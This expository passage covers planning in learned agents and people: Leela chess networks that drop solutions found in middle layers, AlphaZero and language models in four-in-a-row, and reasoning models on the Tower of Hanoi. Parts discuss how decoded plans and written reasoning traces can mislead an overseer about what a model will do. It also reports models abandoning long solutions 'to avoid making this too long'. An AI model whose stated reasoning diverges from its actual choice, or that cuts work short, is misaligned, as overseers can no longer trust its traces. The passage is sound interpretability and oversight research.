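In some puzzles those remaining layers discard the answer. In one position, Black can take on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move. The capture had 88 per cent of the weight with two layers still to run, 31 per cent one layer later, and 6 per cent in the output. The network instead retreated the queen to c8, which loses.

Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. They searched for them with nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but required the right move to be the network's top choice at some earlier layer and not in the output. To ensure that the network could handle the rest of the line, they also required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above one half once the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and 23,601 that the network solved. Forgotten puzzles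 also occur in other Leela networks, but the researchers investigated the causes in only one.

The network still seems to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them, patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. In the queen example, it cut the capture's remaining probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

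| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of a probe for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Average chance of winning, according to the value output, at the puzzle position | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| The same after the right move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

It is harder to show that lookahead produced the answer that later disappeared. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the right move still ranked first just before the final layer. Zeroing the single weight cost the move its first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Also zeroing a second weight, which partly backs up the first, raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum figures, because the information can take other routes. But in the remaining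 puzzles, the middle layers may have found the right move by pattern recognition, with lookahead only adding support for it.

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value output also gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. The researchers got these values by feeding the network the position after each move separately, so the comparison shows that the network can evaluate the right move once it has been made on the board. It doesn't show that one part of the network detects the win beforehand while another part overrides it, because at the puzzle position the value output misses the win too. In the queen example, it put Black's chance of winning at 1.4 per cent before the capture and 99.8 per cent after it.

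### A preference for safe chess

In 87 per cent of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the right moves are checks or captures. In 68 per cent, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to what they call safety priors. "Safety" here means safe chess, such as a well-protected king and few threats from the opponent, not the safety of AI systems.

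They measured the preference with terms from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as king safety. A move m from position s to position s′ changes a term c by c(s′) − c(s). The average improvement in the term from a move drawn from a layer's policy is Σ π(m) × [c(s′) − c(s)], where the sum covers all legal moves and π(m) is the probability the layer gives to m. In the early and middle layers, the preferred moves do more to create threats and expose the opponent's king. In later layers, they do more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

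The researchers steered the network to test whether this shift causes the forgetting. They used ordinary game positions to find the direction in its activity that corresponds to a stronger preference for a given term, then pushed the activity the opposite way while the network worked on puzzles. Weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, just before the final layer, worked best, recovering 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed without steering, but failed 129 that it had solved.

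Pushing in random directions helped much less, so the content of the preference evidently matters. But steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that the network had never solved at any layer, where there was no earlier answer to recover. Steering makes the network play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. The 71.7 per cent is therefore good evidence that caution keeps the right move out of the output, but it doesn't show that the final layers drop each solution for that reason.

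Lin and colleagues report a similar case in the newer Leela network. White had a checkmate in one move, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8 per cent, behind a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the mate's probability to 90.6 per cent. They conclude that the network had overrated defensive considerations. That effect is large, but their explanation rests on further interventions on the defensive features themselves, which changed the moves' probabilities by only two to four percentage points.

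Leela's policy learns to match the results of a search, but that search does not generally favour the quiet moves the network preferred in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so training on them would have pushed the network towards the solution. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network applied a habit that suits ordinary games.

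### When the plan is right and the move is different

The forgotten puzzles are awkward for an overseer because the decoded plan passes the tests that usually inspire confidence. Its moves are correct, a probe can read them fairly well, and interfering with them changes the network's output. But the interference changes the probability of a move that the network does not play. In the queen example, lookahead raised the probability of the capture from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent, while the retreat to c8 had 37 per cent. An overseer who read the forced mate in the middle layers would have expected a queen sacrifice, but the network retreated.

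This was common in the positions studied, with one forgotten puzzle for every 2.7 solved. Those positions were deliberately hard, and the rate in ordinary games is unknown. Taking the move from the second-to-last layer would not be a general fix, because that layer's policy is rated 1670, about 600 points below the full network. The final layer therefore improves far more choices than it spoils.

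The probe would also be less useful in practice than its 79 per cent suggests. It needs a first move to start from, and for the forgotten puzzles Sandmann and colleagues supplied the right one, because the network had not chosen it. An overseer who didn't already know the solution would have to run the probe on each plausible move, and would get a set of possible continuations without knowing which one the network was going to follow.

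The candidate masters who missed the three-move mate in Bilalić's experiment made a mistake that looks much like Leela's from outside, since in both cases a strong player seems to overlook a quick win. The candidate masters rarely looked at the squares that mattered, so they had probably never found the mate, whereas Leela's middle layers had found the answers to the forgotten puzzles. An overseer who sees a wrong move therefore has some evidence that a person did not find the answer, but weaker evidence that Leela did not, since it solved most of those puzzles once the researchers had steered it away from caution.

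The full Leela engine recovers forgotten puzzles without steering when its normal search is switched on and it has enough time. The search makes the sacrifice on its internal board, and the value output then rates the resulting position as winning. The network's bias toward retreating only slows the search. Someone who studied the network alone and correctly predicted the retreat could therefore still be wrong about what the engine would play.

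## Four-in-a-row: people and AlphaZero on the same game

Estimates of planning depth in chess are hard to compare, and researchers have struggled to build models that predict what an individual chess player will do. A group at New York University therefore studies planning with a smaller game, four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four pieces in an unbroken line, in any direction, wins, and the game is a draw if the board fills up without one. Players can place a piece on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the lowest empty space in a column.

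The board has only 45 ways to make four in a row, so beginners soon know what to look for. But it allows about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, and playing well means looking several moves ahead. Many laboratory planning tasks end after a few steps, which limits how far ahead even the best planner can look. Few people have played this game before, so researchers can follow players almost from their first move. They can also train agents on it. A long computer search can work out who should win from nearly any position, which gives researchers a standard for judging both people and agents.

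### A model of how people search

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) built a computer model of a human player to estimate, without asking people, how far ahead they look (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*). The model starts with a quick estimate of how good a position is, based on five features: how close each player's pieces are to the centre, pairs of adjacent pieces, pairs with a gap, threes, and completed fours. A pair or a three counts only if the other squares in its line of four are empty, since otherwise it can't become a four.

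The value of a position s is V(s) = Σ wᵢ × [φᵢ(s, self) − φᵢ(s, opponent)], where φᵢ measures feature i for a given player and wᵢ is the feature's weight. If a pair is worth 1 and a three is worth 4, a player with one of each is ahead of an opponent with two pairs by 5 − 2 = 3. Another factor adjusts the value of patterns belonging to the player who moves next, because that player can win immediately with a three, while the other player's three can be blocked first.

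The model then refines these estimates with best-first search, which always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. Van Opheusden and colleagues illustrate it with a position where Black has two candidate moves, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model follows the first and finds three replies for White, leading to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the value of Black's first move drops to 0.3. The second move, at 1.8, now looks better, so the model explores it next. If its value falls below 0.3, the model can go back to the first move, much as Cortlever kept going back to his rook move.

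Two shortcuts keep the search small. Whenever the model lists the moves available in a position, it prunes (discards) those whose value falls too far below the best one, though it can discard a move whose strength only shows later. The model also stops with a fixed probability after each round of search. If that probability is 1 in 100, it searches for about 100 rounds on average.

The model also drops some patterns at random before each search, such as a particular three on the bottom row, and ignores them until it has moved. If a dropped pattern is the opponent's three, the model may fail to block it no matter how far ahead it looks. The model adds a random error to every value and occasionally plays a random move.

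The model describes each player with ten numbers, including the weights, the pruning threshold, the stopping probability and the rate of overlooking. The researchers adjust these numbers until the model's choices match the player's as closely as possible. They then run the fitted model on thousands of positions from real games and, each time its search stops, measure the length of the line it considers best for both sides. The average length, counting both players' moves, is the player's planning depth, which depends mostly on the stopping probability. Planning depth is therefore inferred from the model that best imitates the player, rather than observed directly.

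### How closely the model matches people

In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted the exact square a player chose for 40.8 per cent of moves not used to fit it. A random guess among 20 empty squares would be right 5 per cent of the time. Removing the search, the feature-based values or the overlooking made the model's predictions worse. The model was less accurate at predicting which of two moves people would prefer in positions selected to be difficult. It was right 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Thirty observers who watched short stretches of play could barely tell the model's games from people's, and 55.4 per cent of their judgements were correct.

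A different process could produce similar moves, so none of this shows that people search as the model does. Eye movements are a more independent check. Van Opheusden and colleagues tracked the gaze of ten people during play and mapped how much attention each empty square received. They fitted the model to each person's moves alone, then compared the attention map with a map of the squares the model visited in its search. The two maps had an average correlation of 0.535. People looked more at squares on the model's best line, up to seven moves deep, and the effect was strongest for the nearest moves.

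Some of that match probably arises because people tend to look at the important squares in a position, which the model also favors, whether or not they are planning. The maps also leave out the order in which people looked at the squares. The gaze data give more direct evidence that players overlook patterns. When the model could explain a player's move only by a missed pattern, the player had usually not looked at the square the model would otherwise have chosen. The candidate masters in Bilalić's chess experiment also rarely looked at the squares they needed.

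### Practice and depth

Thirty other people played five sessions against computer opponents, with at most two days between sessions. Their average Elo rating rose by about 90 points, enough to score about 0.63 points per game against a player at their old level. Their fitted planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total, and they overlooked fewer patterns. The feature weights did not improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Players moved slightly faster in the later sessions, so they did not gain the extra depth by taking longer.

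The trend also appeared outside the laboratory, among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game who had each played at least 100 games. Between their first 20 games and their last 20, fitted depth rose by roughly 0.9 moves. Their feature weights improved too, but these had started out worse than the laboratory players' weights.

A further experiment tested whether fitted depth measures how much a player calculates. If it does, it should increase when people have longer to think. Thirty people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their fitted depth rose slightly with the limit, but their play did not improve. According to the fitted model, people overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching further.

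De Groot found that grandmasters looked hardly any deeper than experts, but his finding came from strong players and a single position. The four-in-a-row players were beginners becoming competent, and their depth is an average over thousands of positions. Both results can be right if depth grows early in learning and later depends more on how much the position requires.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) discuss the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The study gives a reason to think that recognising patterns helps players look ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who had never played, then asked them to rebuild the boards. In one position, 16 of the experienced players correctly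 put back a three-piece pattern on the bottom row, compared with eight of the newcomers. Players who take in such patterns more easily could evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

The estimated planning depth is less certain than its increase with skill. The model usually fits people best with a depth of four to six moves, but players report looking less far ahead, and some earlier studies of other tasks also found lower depths. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that random errors build up along each line of play, so the model plans its later moves only loosely. Because it stops at random, it also often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When they made it stop once further search was unlikely to change its choice, the estimated depth fell. People's moves don't show exactly when they stop searching, so the data can't determine the true depth.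 Estimated depth still increased with skill under a range of stopping rules.

### When spoken and fitted depth disagree

One way to check fitted depth is to have the same people think aloud. Li, Lin and Ma did this with 34 people in *Studying Human Planning with the “Think-Aloud” Method*. Participants first played 40 quick games against computer opponents, and the researchers used these games to fit the participants' depth. Participants then spent about 40 minutes on ten puzzles, each with a single best move that led to a forced win (one the opponent cannot prevent). They could think aloud for as long as they liked, but then had five seconds to make their move.

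Li and colleagues analysed what nine of the participants said. For each person, they took the length of the longest line of moves spoken on each puzzle and averaged it over the ten puzzles. The mean was 2.6 moves.

Fitted depth for the same nine people averaged 8.0 moves, about three times the depth they described aloud. If everyone had said aloud about a third of what they were planning, the two measures would still rank people in much the same order. The measures were positively correlated (0.45), which fits that explanation, but with only nine people the correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

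The gap may exist because people plan silently, which Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for when thoughts take the form of images. The puzzle results are only weak evidence against this explanation. Six of the ten puzzles were wins in four, which take seven moves counting both players' moves, about the average fitted depth. People solved only 1.79 of the ten puzzles on average, and nobody solved more than five. However, a player could look seven moves ahead along the wrong line and still fail to solve the puzzle.

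The problem may be the measure of fitted depth itself. Among the 28 participants whose games Li and colleagues analysed, fitted depth averaged 7.2 moves and had almost no correlation with playing strength (−0.007), whereas van Opheusden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 in their own experiments. If fitted depth did not track strength in this group, it may not have tracked planning either.

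The two measures also come from different tasks. Playing forty games in about 25 minutes leaves less than 40 seconds per game, while the puzzles had no time limit and required a long attack. Fitted depth changes with the time available, so hurried games may reveal little about how the same person plans without time pressure. Comparing the two measures on the same moves would be better, for instance by having people think aloud during ordinary games.

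Finally, the sample was small and the players were probably new to the game. With nine people, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so we can't tell whether the two measures rank people alike. Beginners may also differ too little in depth for either measure to rank them reliably.

The fitted figure seems less reliable than the spoken one here, given the missing link with playing strength and the hurried games, but that does not make the spoken figure a full account of what people considered. Until someone measures both on the same moves, it is reasonable to say that these players look either seven or eight moves ahead or two or three, depending on the method.

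### How AlphaZero divides its search

Researchers can read the search depth of a learned agent with built-in search directly, because the program stores the search tree. In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained such agents on the same board. Each agent had a network with a policy and a value output, and used Monte Carlo tree search to choose its moves. In each round of training, it played 100 games against itself, then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The new network replaced the old one only if it won more than half of its games against it.

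The search consists of many short passes through the tree, called simulations. At each position in a pass, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the weight the policy gives the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often. The second term shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others.

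Suppose an agent can either block an opponent's pair or start an attack that wins by force. The policy gives the block a probability of 0.98 and the attack 0.02. Simulations of the block average 0.1, the untried attack starts with a Q of 0, and c is 1. After 64 simulations, all of the block, the block scores 0.1 + 0.98 × 8/65 ≈ 0.22 and the attack scores 0.02 × 8 = 0.16, so the search continues with the block. The attack's score becomes higher only after 99 simulations. An agent limited to 100 would try the winning move once, on its last simulation, and play the block.

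A poor policy can therefore send nearly all of a short search down the wrong branch, where searching further does not help. With many more simulations, the same agent would search the attack again and could find that it wins.

### Winning games and failing puzzles

The best eight agents had Elo ratings about 90 points above the strongest human player in the comparison, which gives them an expected score of about 0.63 per game against that player. This is a clear but not overwhelming advantage. "Superhuman" also means less here than in chess, because no one has spent a career on four-in-a-row.

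Lin and colleagues then gave the agents 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves by making one threat after another. The agents failed 45 per cent of them. A workshop abstract with almost the same title, *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, reports a failure rate of 93 per cent for the same kind of agent and the same approach, but doesn't explain the difference. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. It probably reflects different agents, different puzzles or a stricter definition of success, such as requiring the whole winning sequence instead of the first move.

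Whether the agents did better or worse than people depends on which figure is used. Li and colleagues' participants solved 18 per cent of their ten puzzles, which also had forced wins in three to five moves. The agents solved either 55 per cent of theirs, about three times the human rate, or 7 per cent, less than half of it. The comparison is rough because the people and the agents faced different numbers of puzzles, and success may have been defined differently. The puzzles do show that agents stronger than any of the people could miss forced wins, though people might not have found those wins either. The participants in the think-aloud study mostly failed too.

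In some failures, the agent blocked the opponent's patterns instead of building its own threats. Leela's preference for safe moves in chess led to similar mistakes. Leela's middle layers had often favoured the right move before the network output a different one, but nobody has shown that the four-in-a-row networks ever found the win.

To look for the cause, Lin and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the network had learned the patterns in van Opheusden's model of human players. The probes detected threes in the middle layers and the value output, although the agent had never seen a human game. They did not detect a comparable representation of pairs. An agent that recognises threes but not pairs might notice a threat only when it is one move from completion, and overlook the moves that prepare it. However, a probe can miss information that a network uses, as happened with Huang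 and Chang's shape-counting network, so this result alone doesn't establish that the agent had no representation of pairs.

In a second analysis, the researchers recorded the network's activity on 14,907 positions and broke it down into a small number of recurring components, without specifying any patterns in advance. Several components followed rows, columns or diagonals, so the network had organised the board in a way people can recognise. Having recognisable components was evidently not enough for the network to solve the puzzles.

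The researchers then tried to repair the agent by adding a value function based on human players to its policy and value. This function included the adjacent and separated pairs that the probes had not found. Lin and colleagues report a "13% improvement in puzzle-solving accuracy", and the workshop abstract gives 15 per cent, but neither figure is labelled as percentage points or as a proportion of the earlier score. If the agents began by solving 7 per cent of puzzles, a gain of 15 percentage points would bring them to 22 per cent, while a relative gain of 15 per cent would bring them only to about 8. If they began at 55 per cent, the 13 per cent gain would bring them to 68 per cent if measured in percentage points, or about 62 if relative.

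On any of these readings, the agents still failed many of the puzzles. The repair suggests, more strongly than the probes do, that the agents gave too little weight to patterns that people use. But valuing pairs more highly also encourages an agent to attack, which these puzzles reward. Making Leela play less cautiously had a similar effect on chess puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Testing an agent with a general push towards attack, but without the human features, would show how much of the gain came from those features.

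The failure rate may not apply to AlphaZero in general, because Lin and colleagues don't report how many simulations their agents ran for each move, and a longer search can make up for a poor policy. The full Leela engine, for example, finds sacrifices that its network alone misses. But the distinction between winning and playing perfectly applies more widely. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position, and superhuman play as beating people or strong practical opponents. It studies the gap between them in two games where an exact solver can check every move: Connect Four and Chomp, in which a player who is winning has to keep leaving the opponent in a losing position. An agent may win most of its games while giving away won positions that its opponents fail to exploit, so an overseer can't conclude from a high rating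 that the agent will find a forced win when there is one.

### Language models on the same board

Language models are a third kind of player, and they write out their search in words. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. For 14 of the models, they could read the full reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 traces into search trees. On a separate sample, they confirmed that GPT-5's trees closely matched trees drawn up by people.

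The longest line in a language model's trace averaged 1.78 moves, and averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the four to six moves that van Opheusden's model gives for people, but warn that the two figures come from different procedures. The spoken depth of 2.6 moves in Li and colleagues' experiment is more comparable, since both measures count what the player put into words. The gap is much smaller in this comparison, and part of what remains may come from the tasks, because the people were looking for long forced wins while the language models were playing ordinary games.

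Language models that searched more won more often, and the advantage came from considering more first moves. Once the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. Among van Opheusden's players, by contrast, the stronger ones looked further ahead.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the language models used the deeper moves they wrote down. They compared two rules for predicting the final choice from the tree, both using the same kind of feature-based values as the model of human players. The full-tree rule works back from the end of each line, assuming that both sides choose their best moves. The myopic rule uses only the value of the position right after each candidate move. In the earlier example, the full-tree rule selects the move worth 1.8, because White's reply lowers the other move's value from 2.3 to 0.3. The myopic rule ignores that reply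 and selects the other move. The myopic rule better predicted the choices of every language model, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues had found that, for people, a model with search did better than one without.

To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the traces of three language models and let each model choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move, along with the closing statement of the decision, changed the choice in 32, 39 and 60 per cent of turns for the three models. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in under 5 per cent of turns. Restoring the deeper lines too made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the models did not need the deeper text once they had the shallow text, but weaker evidence that the deeper lines never mattered, because a sentence describing a move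 as strong may already contain a conclusion drawn from them.

On turns where the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, predicting the move from the deepest analysis would have been correct 512 times and wrong 1,236 times. A reader of these traces would naturally make that prediction.

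## Tower puzzles and Rush Hour: reasoning back from the goal

In a tower puzzle or Rush Hour, the solver knows the goal from the start, whereas a game of four-in-a-row can end in so many winning positions that a player has little to reason back from. Puzzles with a known goal suit means-ends analysis, a method that Newell and Simon found in think-aloud protocols and named. The solver looks for a difference between the present state and the goal, then for an action that would reduce it. If something prevents that action, the solver makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and approaches it in the same way. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, Newell and Simon also built the method into a computer program, the General Problem Solver, and compared its steps with what people said.

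In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can find the first move by reasoning back from the goal. Three disks are stacked on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The hardest difference to remove is that the largest disk is on the left peg. It can move to the right peg only when the other two disks are on the middle peg. The medium disk can reach the middle peg only when the smallest is on the right peg. The smallest disk can move there immediately, so that is the first move. The only other legal first move puts the smallest disk on the middle peg, and a solver who compared only the two moves couldn't tell which was better.

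The same reasoning works for any number of disks. To move n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the goal peg, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves needed is T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. As the number of disks grows, the list of moves soon becomes too long for anyone to read, though the plan still fits in one sentence.

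### A traffic jam drawn as a tree

The Tower of Hanoi gives the solver almost no choice of subgoals. Most puzzles offer several ways to remove an obstacle, and some of those ways are blocked by other obstacles. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* (Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues, 2024) represents these choices with a kind of tree that the computer scientist James Slagle first used in 1963, in a program that solved calculus problems.

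The study used Rush Hour, a puzzle played on a six-by-six board. The pieces are cars two or three squares long, which can move only forward or backward and can't pass through each other. Sliding a car any distance counts as one move. The goal is to get a red car out the right side of the board.

In one of their positions, Car 1 stands across the red car's path. It could move down one square, down two squares, or up two squares. The way down is clear, but Cars 2 and 3 both block the way up, and each of them can move left. The tree for this position starts from the goal:

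- To free the red car, the solver must move it right, which requires Car 1 to be out of the way.
- To get Car 1 out of the way, the solver can move it down one, down two *or* up two.
- To move Car 1 up, the solver must first clear Car 2 *and* Car 3.
- Car 2 can move left at once, and so can Car 3.

Each subgoal is an OR node, because any one of the actions below it is enough to achieve it. Each action is an AND node, because the solver can take it only after achieving every subgoal below it. If two cars had blocked the red car, the solver would have had to move both. Every branch ends in a move that is available now. Olieslagers and colleagues call these sensible moves, and here there are four: Car 1 down one, Car 1 down two, Car 2 left and Car 3 left. Moving Car 1 down solves the puzzle in two moves, while the route through Cars 2 and 3 takes four.

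Olieslagers and colleagues distinguish this from searching backward through whole board positions. The other cars can be in many arrangements when a Rush Hour puzzle is solved, and a solver who worked backward from one of them might waste effort on positions that can't be reached from the starting board. A solver using the tree only needs to know which cars are in the way.

### Do people reason like this?

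Olieslagers and colleagues recruited 42 people online and offered them 70 puzzles, each with nine cars and a shortest solution of 5, 9, 12 or 14 moves. People could skip puzzles but earned a bonus for solving more. On average they attempted 52 and completed 86 per cent, producing 46,965 board positions for analysis.

Their model of a player has one adjustable number, γ, the probability of giving up a line of thought at any subgoal. A player who gives up makes a random move. Otherwise the player picks equally at random among the actions that would achieve the subgoal. If other cars block that action, the player picks one of them at random to move as the next subgoal, and continues until reaching an available move. The researchers chose the γ that best predicted each person's moves, and the average was 0.07. About 70 per cent of the time, a player with that value would follow a chain of five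 subgoals without giving up.

For the position with Car 1, the model predicts the following:

| What the player does | Probability | With γ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up at once and moves at random | γ | 7.0% |
| Gives up at "get Car 1 out of the way" | γ(1 − γ) | 6.5% |
| Moves Car 1 down one square | (1 − γ)²/3 | 28.8% |
| Moves Car 1 down two squares | (1 − γ)²/3 | 28.8% |
| Tries to move Car 1 up, then gives up | γ(1 − γ)²/3 | 2.0% |
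| Moves Car 2 left | (1 − γ)³/6 | 13.4% |
| Moves Car 3 left | (1 − γ)³/6 | 13.4% |

A real player would surely see that moving Car 1 down is simpler, so more than a quarter seems too high for the detour through Cars 2 and 3. Olieslagers and colleagues left out such preferences to see how much the tree alone could explain.

About 80 per cent of people's moves were sensible when they were far from a solution, and about 90 per cent when they were close. Sensible moves made up a much smaller share of the moves available, especially near the goal. People also preferred moves that took fewer steps of reasoning to find. As they approached a solution, they made fewer mistakes and undid their previous move less often, and at the closest distances they played an optimal move about 85 per cent of the time. The fitted model reproduced these trends.

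The researchers compared the one-parameter model with a "Eureka" model, in which a player moves at random until the solution is close enough to see and then plays almost perfectly. The Eureka model has two parameters, one for the distance at which the player sees the solution and one for lapses, but it predicted people's moves much less well. Its accuracy also jumped suddenly, whereas people improved gradually. A later preprint, *A computational model of backward reasoning in human problem solving*, applied the one-parameter model to Rush Hour and the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi. It reports that the model captured the main trends in both puzzles, unlike the alternatives.

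None of this quite establishes that people reason backward. The Eureka model is easy to beat because it predicts random moves in the very positions where four in five of people's moves were sensible. A model that searches forward a few moves at a time, guided by rough values, as in van Opheusden's work on four-in-a-row, would be harder to beat, but the 2024 study did not test one. Someone who found a good route by searching forward would also make mostly sensible moves, since a move that helps to free the red car is likely to be in the tree.

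In an earlier Rush Hour study, *Predicting human decisions in a sequential planning puzzle*, three members of the same team (Li, Bnaya and Ma, 2019) gave puzzles to 86 people, who could move a car, restart or give up. A move counted as an error if it didn't bring the player closer to a solution. People were more likely to make errors, restart or give up when the solution was further away, when the cars had more freedom to move, and when their previous move had been an error. Li, Bnaya and Ma considered the effects of distance and freedom of movement consistent with tree search. But the backward-reasoning model also predicts more mistakes far from the goal, so error rates alone can't show how people are planning.

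The one-parameter model also treats every move as a new decision. A person who has worked out that Car 3 must move before Car 1 will probably make both moves without reasoning from the red car again. Olieslagers and colleagues suspect that people carry a line of thought across several moves, and suggest using response times or eye movements to detect when they start a new one. They also think people probably combine backward reasoning with forward search, and that a fuller model would include both. An observer can therefore use the model to estimate the odds of a person's next move, but can't yet use it to identify which subgoal the person has in mind.

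### Looking at the goal, then the pieces

Eye-tracking studies of the Tower of London give some idea of how people plan before the first move. In this puzzle, people rearrange coloured balls to match a target arrangement. Hodgson et al. (2000), in *The strategic control of gaze direction in the tower of London task*, used a version that people solved entirely in their heads. The screen showed two arrangements, the workspace and the goal, one above the other. People had to plan the shortest way to turn the workspace into the goal, then indicate how many moves it would take.

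People tended to look at the goal first, at the workspace in the middle of the trial, and at the goal again near the end. This held whether the workspace was at the top or the bottom of the screen, so it wasn't just a habit of reading from top to bottom. Hodgson et al. think the pattern reflects separate phases of problem solving. A natural reading is that people take in the target, work out the moves and then check the result. Kaller, Rahm and colleagues (2009), in *Eye movements and visuospatial problem solving*, also used gaze to identify separable phases.

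The early looks at the goal fit backward reasoning, but a person searching forward would also need to know the target first. The long middle period is even harder to interpret, because the same balls matter whether the person is working out what a move would lead to or what is blocking it. Gaze is better evidence of when someone is planning and which pieces they are considering than of whether they are reasoning forward or backward.

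Gaze can also reveal a poor plan early. In a second experiment, Hodgson et al. found that efficient planners looked selectively at the balls that mattered most for the solution. People who made errors spent more time looking at irrelevant balls and were strongly influenced by the method they had needed for the previous problem. Bilalić's chess players were similarly drawn back to a familiar mate. An observer with an eye tracker might therefore be able to predict a mistake before the person answers.

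### Language models and the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment with learned agents on tower puzzles started a public argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The main ones were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size of the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that can be made harder step by step.

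For the Tower of Hanoi, a model had to write out every move. A program checked the moves and counted the solution as correct only if they were all legal and the stack ended on the right peg. It didn't have to be the shortest. Accuracy fell sharply starting at seven or eight disks and was soon close to zero. As the puzzles approached this point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of room to write more.

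Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models the recursive procedure for solving the puzzle, so they only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps consistently.

Lawsen (2025) objected in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiment had measured how much text the models would write. The comment credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A move takes about ten tokens, so the moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 and those for 13 about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Some models had also stopped partway through a solution, with the explanation "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print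 the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that accuracy fell well before the limit. Lawsen's explanation is that the models chose to stop early. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models usually went wrong long before the end:

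| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens at ten per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always correct |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | First error typically around move 40 or 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | First error typically around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error came before move 50 |

This is a strong reply, because a model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, but these lists contained wrong moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar Hanoi test in which no model ran out of space. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate still dropped at around eight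 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They usually made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

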